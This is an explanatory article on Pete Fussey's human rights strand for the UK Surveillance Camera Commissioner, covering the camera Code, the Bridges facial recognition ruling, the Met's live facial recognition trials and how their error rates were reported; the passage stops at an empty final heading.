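# Pete Fussey's human rights work for the UK Surveillance Camera Commissioner

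## The Commissioner, the camera code and the law on facial recognition

Pete Fussey is a criminologist who led the human rights strand of a national strategy on surveillance cameras in England and Wales while he was a professor at the University of Essex. He did this work for the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, an independent official who promotes good practice in the use of cameras in public places. Fussey's research also informed the Commissioner's guidance on police facial recognition. In 2023, he and William Webster, a professor of public policy at the University of Stirling, wrote a report opposing a plan to abolish the Commissioner's office.

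### The office and its powers

Parliament created the post through the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and the Home Secretary appoints its holder. Tony Porter was Commissioner during Fussey's main work. The Commissioner's functions under the Act are to encourage compliance with the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice (the Code), review how the Code operates, and advise on it, including on changes and breaches.

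None of these lets the Commissioner compel anyone to do anything. As Commissioner, Porter stated in *Facing the Camera* (2020), his guidance to police on facial recognition, that he had no powers of inspection, audit or sanction. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, does have enforcement powers. The two remits overlap because footage of an identifiable person is personal data.

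Porter therefore relied largely on requests. He surveyed police forces on their compliance with the Code, and all 45 chief officers replied. He also asked forces and councils to name a senior officer responsible for it. According to the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2020), every relevant force did so, as did about 95% of local authorities. That is a good response to a regulator with no sanctions, but it shows only that they were willing to fill in forms and appoint people. Porter could not send inspectors to see how the cameras were used. In the same report, he wrote that he did not seek powers of sanction or enforcement, but he argued for moving his functions into the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees covert surveillance, partly because it already had an inspection regime.

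### The Code and who must follow it

The Home Secretary issued the Code in June 2013. The first of its 12 guiding principles is that a camera system must have a specified purpose, in pursuit of a legitimate aim, and meet an identified pressing need. The Code covers facial recognition in only a few lines. Operators must validate the system and be able to justify its use as proportionate, and a human must intervene before any decision that affects someone adversely. Operators should also have a clear policy on whose details go into the database that the software searches.

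The Act requires "relevant authorities", chiefly the police, police and crime commissioners and local authorities, to "have regard" to the Code, which is a weaker duty than having to obey it. Departing from the Code does not by itself make a police force liable to civil or criminal proceedings. But the Code is admissible as evidence, and a court may take into account an authority's failure to have regard to it. In the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's guidance, Porter added that police should tell prosecutors who want to rely on camera images about any such failure, so that the prosecutors can decide whether the defence must know.

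Everyone else may adopt the Code voluntarily. Porter called it "absolute nonsense" that the smallest parish council had to have regard to the Code while operators of huge and intrusive systems did not. His main example was hospitals. A hospital may run hundreds of cameras, with body-worn video on its security staff and number plate readers in its car parks, and it films people when they are arguably at their most vulnerable. He also wanted the duty to cover Transport for London, the Highways Agency, rail franchises and educational establishments.

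The government told Porter that the Data Protection Act 2018 already gave enough reassurance about such cameras. He was not persuaded, because data protection law governs what happens to the information a camera produces, while he was concerned about the decision to put people under surveillance at all. The government's earlier promise to keep the Code under review and consider adding to the list of authorities strengthened his case. Some organisations had adopted the Code voluntarily, mostly parking companies, with 60 members of two trade bodies completing the Commissioner's self-assessment. Porter admitted that he wondered why an organisation would adopt a code it had no legal duty to follow.

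### The national strategy

As Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Porter had a wide remit and a small office, so he recruited outsiders. In March 2017, after a six-week consultation on a draft, he launched *A National Surveillance Camera Strategy for England and Wales*. The Strategy had ten strands, each with its own expert leader and delivery plan. Four covered camera operators: the police, councils, operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that adopt the Code voluntarily. The other six covered the industry that makes and installs the equipment, technical standards, staff training, regulation, future technologies, and public debate (termed "civil engagement").

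Human rights appeared throughout the document as a general aim but had no strand of their own until Fussey joined, which brought the number of strands to 11.

The strand leaders were unpaid. They included Webster, who ran civil engagement, and the head of security at Barnsley Hospital, who ran the strand on voluntary adopters. In the 2018/19 annual report, Porter complained that government support for this effort was inadequate. He had asked for "real and meaningful resource" the year before, and his team had since shrunk. The office had a budget of £300,000, a part-time Commissioner and three members of staff. At times that year it was 25% to 50% short of staff because it could not fill vacancies. Porter was asking for money, so his complaint should be read with some caution, but he gave specific figures in a report laid before Parliament.

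The statutory duty is to have regard to the Code, and the Strategy was the Commissioner's own programme for encouraging people to do so. *Creating a National Surveillance Camera Strategy*, a University of Stirling submission on the impact of Webster's research, overstates the Strategy's legal force by saying that named authorities are legally obliged to follow its principles and practices.

### How live facial recognition works

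By 2019 one technology dominated the debate about the Code. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find, at once or within minutes. The judges set out the process in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the leading case on the subject:

1. Police compile a watchlist of facial images, often from custody photographs. The software turns the features of each face into numerical values.
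2. A camera films people as they come into view.
3. The software detects the faces in the footage and isolates each one.
4. It extracts the features of each face to make a biometric template, a set of measurements unique to that image.
5. It compares the template with those on the watchlist.
6. It produces a similarity score for each comparison. A higher score means that the two images are more likely to show the same person.
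7. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the software alerts a human operator, who looks at both images and decides whether officers nearby should act.

If the threshold is too low, the system flags many people who are not on the watchlist, and if it is too high, the system misses people who are. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but in most systems the police can choose their own.

South Wales Police, which led the national trials, used the technology about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. Its system could scan 50 faces a second and may have scanned around 500,000 faces during the deployments of 2017 and 2018. On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van in Queen Street, a shopping street in Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. The three watchlists covered one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects. The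 software produced ten possible matches. Eight were correct, and officers made two arrests.

When the system found no match, it deleted the face and its template immediately, although the force kept the ordinary video for 31 days. Nearly everyone scanned was of no interest to the police. This is the main difference from fingerprints and DNA, which police usually take from one known person at a time. A camera can collect facial biometrics from a crowd without anyone's cooperation or knowledge.

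### The human rights test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has effect in British law through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects private life. The state may interfere with private life only if the interference passes a series of tests.

The interference must first have a basis in domestic law that people can find and understand, and whose consequences they can foresee. That law must also limit official discretion. If the scope of a power depends in practice on the will of whoever exercises it, the interference is not "in accordance with the law". Published local policies can supply part of the legal basis, so police do not always need a dedicated statute.

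The interference must also have a legitimate aim, such as public safety or preventing crime, and it must be necessary. A useful or desirable measure is necessary only if it meets a pressing social need and the authorities can give relevant and sufficient reasons for it.

British courts consider proportionality last, so a measure without a proper legal basis fails however modest its effects. To assess proportionality, they ask whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that objective, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community.

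Besides privacy, Porter's guidance lists freedom of assembly, association, expression, and thought, belief and religion among the rights at stake, as well as protection from discrimination in the enjoyment of these rights. Someone who knows that police are scanning faces outside a mosque or along the route of a march may stay away, and this loss of freedom has little to do with what happens to the data.

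### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was in Queen Street on the day of the December 2017 deployment and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018, where police were using the same system. He was not on a watchlist. He said that he saw no warning about the cameras until he was close to the van. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he challenged the force under Article 8, data protection law and the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality. Porter intervened in the case as Commissioner, and Fussey contributed to his submission.

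The High Court initially dismissed Bridges's claim on every ground in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (4 September 2019). Lord Justice Haddon-Cave and Mr Justice Swift accepted that scanning a face engages Article 8 even if the system discards the data almost at once. But they found that data protection legislation, the Code and the force's own policies, taken together, provided a sufficient legal framework. They thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to specify exactly which offences could put someone on a watchlist. They also considered the two deployments proportionate because each was open, limited in time and area, and led to no wrongful arrest.

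Porter's position was awkward. He had told the High Court that the Code provided a "full system approach" to regulating cameras, and the judges agreed. In his annual report, he meanwhile described the Code as increasingly out of date and the government's progress in revising it as "glacial".

On 11 August 2020 three appeal judges unanimously reversed much of the decision. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) records that Bridges succeeded on three of his five grounds.

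The most important issue was the legal basis. The Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition between ordinary police record-keeping, for which general legal principles had been enough, and the long-term retention of fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new and automated, and it processed sensitive data about large numbers of people of no interest to the police. The judges accepted that a more intrusive measure needs more precise law, and found that the existing framework left individual officers too much discretion on two questions.

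One question was who could go on a watchlist. The force's documents listed suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, which the judges thought objective enough, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone the police took an interest in. The other question was where the cameras could go. Counsel for the police could point to little more than a statement that the force had tried the system at all kinds of events, from large concerts and sports fixtures to indoor arenas. That statement set no limit on future use. No policy required, for example, reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be there.

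The other two successful grounds concerned the force's preparation. The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the assumption that it was not infringing Article 8, so it had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights. It had also breached the equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The High Court had excused the force because nobody had suggested in April 2017 that the software might discriminate. The appeal judges held that the duty included making enquiries. They noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

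Bridges lost on proportionality, where the court's reasoning is more open to dispute. His lawyers argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone scanned, not on him alone. The judges replied that he had complained only of the use of the technology against him, and that a negligible intrusion does not become more serious because many people experience it. That makes it hard for a single claimant to get a court to consider the scale of the scanning, which is much of what worries critics. The judges did accept that a challenge to a general policy might require them to consider the effect on other people. They also rejected a ground about whether the force had an adequate policy document for handling sensitive data, holding that the High Court had been right to leave the point undecided.

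The barrister Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, described the ruling as the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The ruling did not ban the technology. Both sides accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition, and the judges ruled only on its local use in South Wales, as Porter's counsel had urged. The force did not seek to appeal, and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the findings.

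The judges left others to decide whether the missing rules belonged in a national document or in each force's policies, though they suggested that amending the Code might bring some consistency. They also looked at the facial recognition guidance that Porter had published in March 2019, which contained no requirements for local policies on who could go on a watchlist or where cameras could be used. Porter replaced the guidance in November 2020, three months after the judgment.

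## The human rights strand and its four tasks

In 2018 Porter added an eleventh strand, on human rights, data and technology, to the Strategy, which had begun in March 2017, and asked Fussey to lead it. Porter dated Fussey's leadership from 2018 in a testimonial that appears in the University of Essex's *Improving the oversight and regulation of advanced digital surveillance*, a submission to a national assessment of research. Fussey announced the strand publicly on 21 January 2019. This is consistent with a 2018 start, because by then he had already done most of the work of recruiting an expert panel.

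Fussey was a director of the Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy, a network of academics. He also led the surveillance research in a £4.7 million project on human rights and big data at the University of Essex. When the university announced his appointment, Porter called it "an easy decision" and said that Fussey would help "to inform and forge policy and legislation in this area".

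### The case for a human rights approach

Fussey (2019), in *Launching the human rights, data and technology strand of the national surveillance camera strategy*, rejected the idea that surveillance is a choice between liberty and security. He objected that this framing hides many of the harms surveillance can do, assumes that surveillance makes people safer, and implies that people must give up some liberty to get more security. He argued that people can have both or lose both. For example, if a city's cameras record everyone but prevent no crime, residents lose liberty without becoming safer. Fussey added that the state has a legal duty to provide both, citing the European Convention on Human Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although the Declaration is not a binding treaty.

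He thought "privacy versus security" was narrower still. Surveillance can also affect freedom of expression, assembly and association, and freedom from discrimination. A police force can answer many privacy objections by deleting data quickly, but that doesn't help someone whom officers stop because the software is less accurate on faces like theirs. Fussey also pointed out that surveillance does not harm everyone equally, so he wanted to go beyond simple measures of public acceptance and talk to all the communities likely to be affected. Most people may be content with cameras because the police rarely stop them.

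Fussey acknowledged that ethical debate was important but preferred to rely on human rights law, because it has accepted standards and makes surveillance accountable to the rule of law. Under that law, operators need a legal basis and must consider necessity, proportionality and collateral intrusion (intrusion on people other than the target). An organisation can write its own ethics principles and judge whether it has kept to them, but someone like Bridges can take it to court over Convention rights.

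Fussey wanted to hear from camera operators as well as their critics. He had worked with police and security agencies in Britain and the United States, and found they wanted clarity and certainty about the rules too. He called campaigners indispensable and did not want to suppress disagreement. But he thought recommendations were most likely to reach everyday practice if the people who used the technology supported them.

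People can accept the legal test and still disagree about the answer. In the Cardiff deployment that Bridges challenged, eight hours of scanning led to two arrests. To decide whether this was necessary, a court would want to know whether officers could have found the two people in some other way. That is a question of fact, and the police hold most of the evidence. Someone must then judge whether two arrests justify scanning everyone who walks down a shopping street. Human rights law provides a procedure for making that judgement but does not determine the result. The proportionality test ends in a balancing exercise, which brings back some of the weighing that Fussey wanted to get away from. But the authorities must first show a legal basis and a pressing need, which is a real improvement on a general appeal to security.

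Later Commissioners were still dealing with this problem. Fraser Sampson, who took the combined post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner in 2021, hosted a debate on facial recognition at the London School of Economics in June 2022. In his *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2023), he attributed the main tension partly to the lack of any express requirement for users to show why the technology was necessary and proportionate. He wanted police figures to compare the number of arrests and the seriousness of the offences with the number of faces scanned. In February 2026 Webster, by then Commissioner himself, was still calling for a regulatory regime that would put principles such as necessity into practice (*Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, 2026).

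### The four tasks and the panel

Fussey divided his work into four tasks. An undated plan for the strand, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Objective 11*, set these measures and target dates:

| Task | Measure of success | Target date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an expert panel on human rights | Membership of the panel | Completed |
| Survey existing advice on human rights outside the Commissioner's remit | Information on how others use human rights law and ethics principles, how well human rights protections work, where operators need guidance, and where the two approaches conflict | 31 December 2019 |
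| Develop a strategy for setting out core human rights principles for cameras | A report to the panel | To be confirmed |
| Integrate the work with the Commissioner's policy and the other strands | Use of the survey and the principles in other strands and in policy, including future editions of the Strategy | To be confirmed |

The panel's purpose was to give Fussey legal, technical and operational advice. In his 2018/19 annual report as Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Porter listed six members:

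- Jenny Gilmer, the national police lead for CCTV
- Simon McKay, a barrister specialising in surveillance law
- Hannah Couchman of Liberty
- Anne Russell of the Information Commissioner's Office
- Daragh Murray, a human rights lecturer
- Mick Kelly of Porter's own office

The panel had the mix of operators and critics that Fussey had promised, including a senior police officer and the organisation supporting Bridges's case against a police force. Facial recognition dominated public debate at the time, but the panel had no biometrics specialist. Fussey planned to recruit one in 2020, along with people from agencies that use covert surveillance and from police ethics panels. Porter did not record what advice the panel gave. Membership was the only measure of success, so "completed" means only that the panel existed, whether or not it had any influence.

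### What the survey found

Fussey designed the survey to draw on existing discussions elsewhere, to avoid starting "yet another parallel conversation". The survey ran late. Biometric Update's *UK national surveillance camera strategy updated to address human rights* gave mid-2019 as the original target for both the panel and the survey. Porter's 2018/19 report, published in June 2020, described the survey as "nearing completion", with more meetings planned for that year.

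Fussey consulted the United Nations human rights office, the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, police leads and oversight panels, the inspector general for the New York Police Department, civil society groups, and three leading makers of digital surveillance technology. He also looked at opinion polls, interviewed journalists and followed media coverage.

In his testimonial to the University of Essex, Porter credited Fussey's work with five contributions to policy on surveillance oversight. These contributions closely match the findings in chapter 6 of the 2018/19 report.

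Older laws leave accountability gaps because new systems can do things that legislators did not foresee. Manufacturers increasingly design systems that users can adapt to new purposes and connect to other databases, and a system may then no longer fit within one regulator's remit. This also weakens "surveillance by consent", because people cannot agree to later uses of their information that they cannot foresee.

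**Future-proofing** requires regulators to anticipate new technology, which is harder as the technology grows more complex. Fussey's first step was closer work with the Strategy's strand on future technologies. This is the vaguest of the five points because he did not explain how regulators should predict what is coming.

**The blurring of overt and covert surveillance.** Number plate cameras are an example of this blurring. According to the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report January 2020 – March 2021* (2021), about 11,000 of them send around 50 million reads a day to national police systems. A roadside camera is overt, and drivers can see it. But an officer who searches the stored reads for one car may be able to work out where it has been over several weeks without the driver knowing. This may be about as intrusive as covert surveillance, which needs statutory authorisation.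 Porter argued in his 2018/19 report that some overt systems had become as intrusive as covert ones, and that the government should recognise overt state surveillance as an investigatory power. Fussey found a similar blurring between biometrics and other forms of surveillance.

**Oversight across a system's whole life.** Fussey found that public debate concentrated on technology already in use and paid too little attention to decisions made before deployment. He proposed that operators notify regulators before using particularly controversial technology. He also wanted operators to consider the full range of human rights at the outset, which a data protection impact assessment alone would not cover. The flaws that the Court of Appeal found in South Wales Police's assessment, a few weeks after the report came out, support the second proposal. Notification alone would have achieved less, because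 Porter could only have responded with advice.

**Public-private partnerships.** When the police and a private owner work together to watch a shopping centre, only the police must have regard to the Code. Fussey called this problematic because regulators scrutinise partners in the same enterprise unequally. In the foreword to the 2018/19 report, Porter cited news of biometric technology at King's Cross in London and at the Meadowhall and Trafford Centre shopping centres. His survey of police forces had also indicated that chief constables lacked a "strategic grip" on such partnerships.

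Another finding in Chapter 6 is that European courts were producing more judgments on surveillance. Fussey thought regulators could draw principles from these judgments and from the non-binding guidance that other public bodies were issuing.

The chapter does not link any of these findings to the bodies Fussey consulted, so readers cannot tell, for instance, whether the police supported notification. It also does not compare human rights law with ethics principles, although the plan called for information on where the two conflict. That comparison would have helped test a central claim of Fussey's launch post.

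Porter's testimonial is good evidence that he valued the work, but he wrote it for a submission meant to show the impact of Fussey's research. He had also made some of the same points in his report for 2017/18, including that police and private camera systems were becoming more connected. Fussey probably gave Porter better evidence for views he already held, but it is harder to show that he changed Porter's mind.

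### Principles and integration

The third and most ambitious task was to produce a set of core principles for surveillance cameras. Fussey wanted these because principles usually last longer than policies, and regulators could use them to assess new technologies as they appeared. He intended to give the principles first to the other strand leaders, and then to camera users, other regulators and the public. Porter described this task as "in progress" in his 2018/19 report.

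No published version of the principles has been found. The annual report for January 2020 to March 2021 does not mention them, and neither do the passages on the Strategy in the next three annual reports. Fussey may have given the panel a draft, which was all the plan required. The Commissioner's 2020 guidance on facial recognition includes some of his human rights work, but it covers only that technology, while the principles were meant for surveillance cameras in general.

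The fourth task depended on the third and made limited progress. Porter reported that the leader of the policing and regulation strands sat on Fussey's panel, and that Fussey and Webster had secured funding for a public event on biometric surveillance in early 2020. The next annual report does not record whether the event took place. Fussey also planned to work with the local authorities strand on practical problems and with the training strand on course material.

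He also hoped to influence future editions of the Code, but only the Home Secretary could revise it. Sampson wrote in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's 2020/21 report that the Home Office had ruled out any change to the Code's principles. It even rejected as too burdensome a sentence reminding authorities of ethical considerations. After the revised Code took effect in January 2022, Sampson complained in a report as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner that it "made no reference to ethical and human rights considerations". That is too sweeping, because the Code's first principle requires a legitimate aim and a pressing need. He made a narrower and more convincing criticism in the same report, that the Code contained little on ethical practice or on whether surveillance partners respect human rights.

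### How the strand ended

There is no record of a separate closing date for the human rights strand. In February 2020 Porter reviewed the Strategy's achievements in *A farewell looking back to the future part 2* (Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2020). He credited other strands with certification schemes and public events, but described Fussey's only by its aim of "constructive dialogue". The strand remained, with the same objective, in the *National Surveillance Camera Strategy Objectives 2020–2023* (Surveillance Camera Commissioner).

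The 2020/21 annual report has no chapter on the strand. That alone proves little, because three other strands also had no chapter and the pandemic had delayed much of the Strategy. Sampson named Fussey in the report as the Strategy's human rights expert and thanked him for his "continuing support", so Fussey was apparently still involved when the report came out in November 2021.

Work on the whole Strategy stopped in 2023, after the government introduced a bill that would have abolished the Code. In his final report as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2024), Sampson explained that he had paused the work because he did not think it reasonable to ask volunteers to continue with projects that nobody would have a chance to implement.

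His successor, Tony Eastaugh, left it unclear whether the Strategy had ended. The summary of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2024) states that the Commissioner "ended" it, but in the body of the report Eastaugh wrote that it was due to end when the office closed, and that discussions with the strand leaders "remain paused". The office did not close, because the bill fell when the prime minister called the 2024 general election. But the post was vacant from August 2024 until Webster's appointment, according to the government announcement *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner announced*. There is no known record of anyone restarting Fussey's strand.

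## The 2020 guidance on police facial recognition

*Facing the Camera*, the guidance Porter issued to police in November 2020, is much more detailed than the March 2019 version it replaced. He rewrote it to take account of the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Bridges*, police experience and advice from the Strategy's experts. Much of it goes beyond what the law requires, and he stressed that none of his recommendations were binding.

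### Fussey's influence

The main evidence of Fussey's influence is Porter's testimonial in the University of Essex's impact submission. Porter wrote that the research had "a significant influence" on the guidance and was "strongly reflected in sections three, four, six and seven". He valued the research as rare evidence of how police follow authorisation procedures and judge necessity and proportionality in practice.

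This praise, like the Commissioner's praise for the strand, should be treated with caution. In the guidance he thanked the Strategy's contributors in general, and its seven sections name neither Fussey nor his research. Sections four and six deal in detail with problems that Fussey had observed in London, such as poor checks on alerts. Section seven is less closely related to Fussey's work, because it is mostly about elected police and crime commissioners and a certification scheme.

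The university also claims that Fussey's research shaped the March 2019 guidance, and that both documents followed the outcome of the court proceedings. But Porter issued the March 2019 guidance about six months before the High Court ruled and four months before Fussey published his main study of facial recognition, which cites the guidance. Fussey had been observing police trials since June 2018, so he may have advised Porter informally, but the university gives no separate evidence that he did.

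Fussey's part in Bridges is clearer. Porter and his lawyers invited him to contribute to the Commissioner's submission to the Court of Appeal. According to the university, the submission drew on his research throughout, and the research also shaped several of Liberty's arguments. The university sees his influence in the judges' findings on the legal basis and on flaws in how the police assessed necessity. His influence on the legal basis finding is plausible, because excessive police discretion was one of his main concerns. The claim about necessity is overstated, because the judges criticised the force's data protection assessment but rejected Bridges's case on proportionality. The university does not identify which parts of the submission were Fussey's.

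### The study of the London trials

The main research behind these claims is a study of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's largest force, which ran ten "test deployments" of live facial recognition between August 2016 and February 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in a report titled *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, covered the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Fussey watched officers deal with alerts in the control room, talked to the teams on the street and attended briefings. Daragh Murray, a member of Fussey's expert panel, led the legal analysis. They also read the Met's internal documents and interviewed regulators and campaigners, including Porter.

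The Met gave Fussey and Murray open access and chose not to use its right of reply to a draft of their report. After publication it attacked the findings, as Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Thompson wrote that the Met had commissioned the report, but Fussey and Murray stated that their funding came from outside the force, through a research council project.

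No statute expressly authorised the Met to use facial recognition. The force relied on the police's general duty to prevent crime and on the Act that created the Code. Fussey and Murray thought these sources were too vague for people to foresee when and why the police might scan their faces. They concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful. The earliest document they obtained on the Met's legal position dated from July 2018, after five of the ten deployments.

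In Bridges, the Court of Appeal later agreed with part of this analysis. Fussey and Murray had doubted that anything short of explicit authorisation would be enough, but the court accepted that police could rely on their general powers if they had adequate policies. Porter's guidance followed the court.

Officers tended to defer to the software, although the Met told them that an alert never proved someone's identity. At one briefing, an officer described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Officers rejected no alerts until midway through the third deployment that Fussey observed. Across all six deployments, they accepted 26 of 42 alerts and tried to stop the person. They managed to check the identity of 22 people, and the software had misidentified 14 of them.

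In Romford, officers on the street had handheld devices that received alerts at the same time as the control room. At the second Romford deployment, their decisions led to at least five stops, and in three of those they stopped the wrong person. They often overruled colleagues who had decided against a stop, but never overruled a decision to make one. In one case, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later rejected the match.

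Fussey and Murray called this pattern a "presumption to intervene". Officers rejected 16 alerts and grew somewhat more sceptical over time, so they did not trust the software blindly. Crowds and failing radios also left them little time to think. But the law relies on human judgement to catch the software's mistakes, and in nearly two-thirds of the completed identity checks in these trials, officers had accepted a wrong match.

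### The safeguards

Porter wanted police to set out the limits on their discretion in published policies. He asked them to answer six questions before each operation:

- What problem are the police trying to solve, and what evidence do they have of it?
- Who will be on the watchlist, and how will officers choose them?
- Why is facial recognition necessary and proportionate, compared with other tactics?
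- When will the operation start and end, and when will senior officers review it?
- Where will the cameras be, and why do the police expect to find the people they want there?
- How will the system work, how will the public know about it, and what will officers do after an alert?

The "who" and "where" questions address the two gaps the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales. Porter thought a large crowd was not normally enough reason to choose a location. He also asked police to consider whether cameras might keep people away from a place of worship, a school or a protest.

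The "what" question addresses a problem seen at Stratford in London, where briefings justified the cameras as a way to detect offenders, deter crime, disrupt it and move it elsewhere. Fussey and Murray pointed out that each purpose needed its own case for necessity. The purposes can also conflict, because cameras deter people who know about them, but that knowledge also lets wanted people avoid detection by staying away.

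**Proportionality.** Because Porter saw some uses of facial recognition as comparable to covert surveillance, he borrowed a four-part test from the Home Office's code on it. The police should:

1. balance the size and scope of the operation against the seriousness of the crime or harm
2. explain how their methods will cause the least possible intrusion, both for the person they want and for others
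3. consider whether the operation is an appropriate use of the law and a reasonable way to get the information, having considered all reasonable alternatives
4. show what other methods they considered, and why they did not use them or why those methods failed.

Under this test, police looking for a robbery suspect whose address they know would have to explain why they could not just go there. Fussey and Murray had found that the Met did not effectively consider alternatives in its documents. The force classed the technology as "non-intrusive", which was correct under the definition in covert surveillance law, but then treated it as harmless.

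Porter recommended that a senior officer who is not running the operation should approve the watchlist, the similarity threshold and the answers to the six questions, and keep the operation under review. The idea again comes from covert surveillance, where the law requires an authorising officer. Porter allowed exceptions for urgent cases and forces with few staff. The approving officer still works for the same force, and so is only modestly independent. Porter also suggested that local ethics committees scrutinise the decisions.

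The guidance says police should make a new watchlist for each deployment and not reuse an old one for convenience. Porter expected most lists to contain suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people at risk. He was more cautious about including people only because the police want intelligence about them, the category that the Court of Appeal had found too broad. Officers might not stop these people, who might never learn that the police were looking for them. He therefore wanted an officer responsible for authorising covert surveillance to consider such cases first.

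The Met made a new watchlist for each deployment that Fussey observed, but these lists could still contain old information. Officers had to assemble them by hand from several databases, and in Romford the system correctly recognised one person whom the police no longer wanted. Porter also set no minimum seriousness for the offences that could put someone on a watchlist, although Fussey and Murray had criticised the Met for lacking clear criteria on this.

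In all six deployments the Met used the manufacturer's recommended similarity threshold of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. Porter wanted the approving officer to set the threshold for each operation. His advice on thresholds does not cover devices like the handheld ones used in Romford, which also displayed possible matches below the threshold. A force could follow the advice and still let officers on the street act on weaker matches.

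Porter asked senior officers to document how they select, train and assess the people who judge alerts, and said forces should review these people's performance after each operation. He warned that if operators agree with every alert, the process is effectively automated. If they regularly reject alerts, he said, the force should question the quality of the software or the operator. This advice closely matches what Fussey saw in London.

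Police have the same legal duties in a trial of facial recognition as in any other operation. Porter advised them to tell the public what they are testing, when the trial will end and what would count as success. They should first test the system on people whose identities they know.

Fussey and Murray had criticised the Met for mixing research with live policing. In research, a person who avoids the cameras is declining to take part, but police may treat the same behaviour as suspicious. Officers made eight arrests on the first day in Romford. Two resulted from alerts by the main cameras, and four were of people who had hidden their faces or avoided the cameras. Porter told police to distinguish between someone protecting their privacy and someone whose behaviour suggests a crime.

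### Counting the errors

The best-known result of the London study is that police confirmed only 19% of the software's matches as correct. To judge this figure, it helps to sort the counts by the performance measures that Porter later suggested in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's guidance:

| Suggested measure | Result in the six London deployments |
|---|---|
| Alerts that operators accepted or rejected | 26 accepted, 16 rejected |
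| People stopped and confirmed as the person on the watchlist | 8 |
| People stopped and confirmed as someone else | 14 |
| People on the watchlist for whom police action met the purpose of listing them | At most 6 |
| Diversity of the people affected | Not given in the study's tables of alerts |

The system produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat, which leaves 42. Officers accepted 26 of these but lost four people in the crowd, so they checked 22. The fourth measure is lower than the eight correct matches because two of them relied on outdated entries. One was the person in Romford, and the other was someone in Soho whom officers arrested for a less serious offence than the one on the watchlist.

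The same counts produce very different rates, depending on the denominator:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many alerts did police confirm as correct? | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| How many alerts did operators reject? | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| How many people checked were the wrong person? | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| How many of the faces scanned led to a false alert? | False alerts divided by all faces scanned | Far lower |

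When they evaluated the South Wales trials, researchers at Cardiff University defined false positives as alerts that operators rejected. Others calculate an error rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned. If the cameras had scanned 50,000 people, for example, 34 false alerts would be an error rate of 0.07%. This rate measures how likely a passer-by is to trigger a false alert, not how likely an alert is to be right. Most people in a crowd are not on the watchlist, so even a very low error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

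Journalists turned the 19% into a failure rate. Thompson wrote that the system was "81 per cent inaccurate", and Davies's (2019) article for ABC News was titled *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police were innocent*. Neither claim follows from the data, and Fussey and Murray warned against this reading in a footnote. Police never checked identity for 20 of the 42 alerts, because they rejected 16 and lost the person in four others. They confirmed only 14 alerts, or 33%, as wrong. The share of correct alerts could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 67%. It was probably near the lower end, because some of the rejected alerts were obvious mistakes, including two that matched people of different sexes. "Innocent" is also wrong in at least one case. The system misidentified a person in Soho, but officers found that the person was wanted for something else and made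 an arrest.

The 64% figure is the most useful for judging the trials as policing, because it reflects mistakes by both the software and the officers. But it is based on only 22 people, so one different result would change it by almost five percentage points.

### Where Porter and Fussey differed

Porter rejected the term "false positive". He argued that the software only flags two images as similar and does not identify anyone. If police stop someone who looks very like a person on the watchlist, the software has arguably worked correctly, and a human decided to act. Fussey and Murray used the term in their tables but avoided it in their main results for a different reason. They could not know whether an alert was false unless someone had checked the person's identity, so they wrote of "verified" correct and incorrect matches.

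Porter was right that the operator shares responsibility. But his argument is weak for alerts that match people of different sexes, and it could make software errors harder to detect. He did accept that clearly mistaken alerts might be evidence of inaccuracy and relevant to the equality duty. His own measures also count mistaken stops, which matter most to the people stopped.

The disagreement over proportionality is more important. Fussey and Murray criticised the Met for giving too little weight to the effect on people it scanned who were not on the watchlist. Porter also told police to consider these people, but he followed the Court of Appeal's reasoning that a very slight intrusion does not become weightier because many people experience it.

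The judges had left open the possibility of a different answer in a challenge to a general policy. Porter was advising forces on their general policies, so the judges' reasoning applies less well to his guidance. It is also hard to reconcile with the first part of his proportionality test, under which police should consider the size and scope of an operation. Fussey and Murray's approach is more convincing here, because a police force deciding whether to scan 50 people or 50,000 should take the difference into account.

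### Calls for a moratorium

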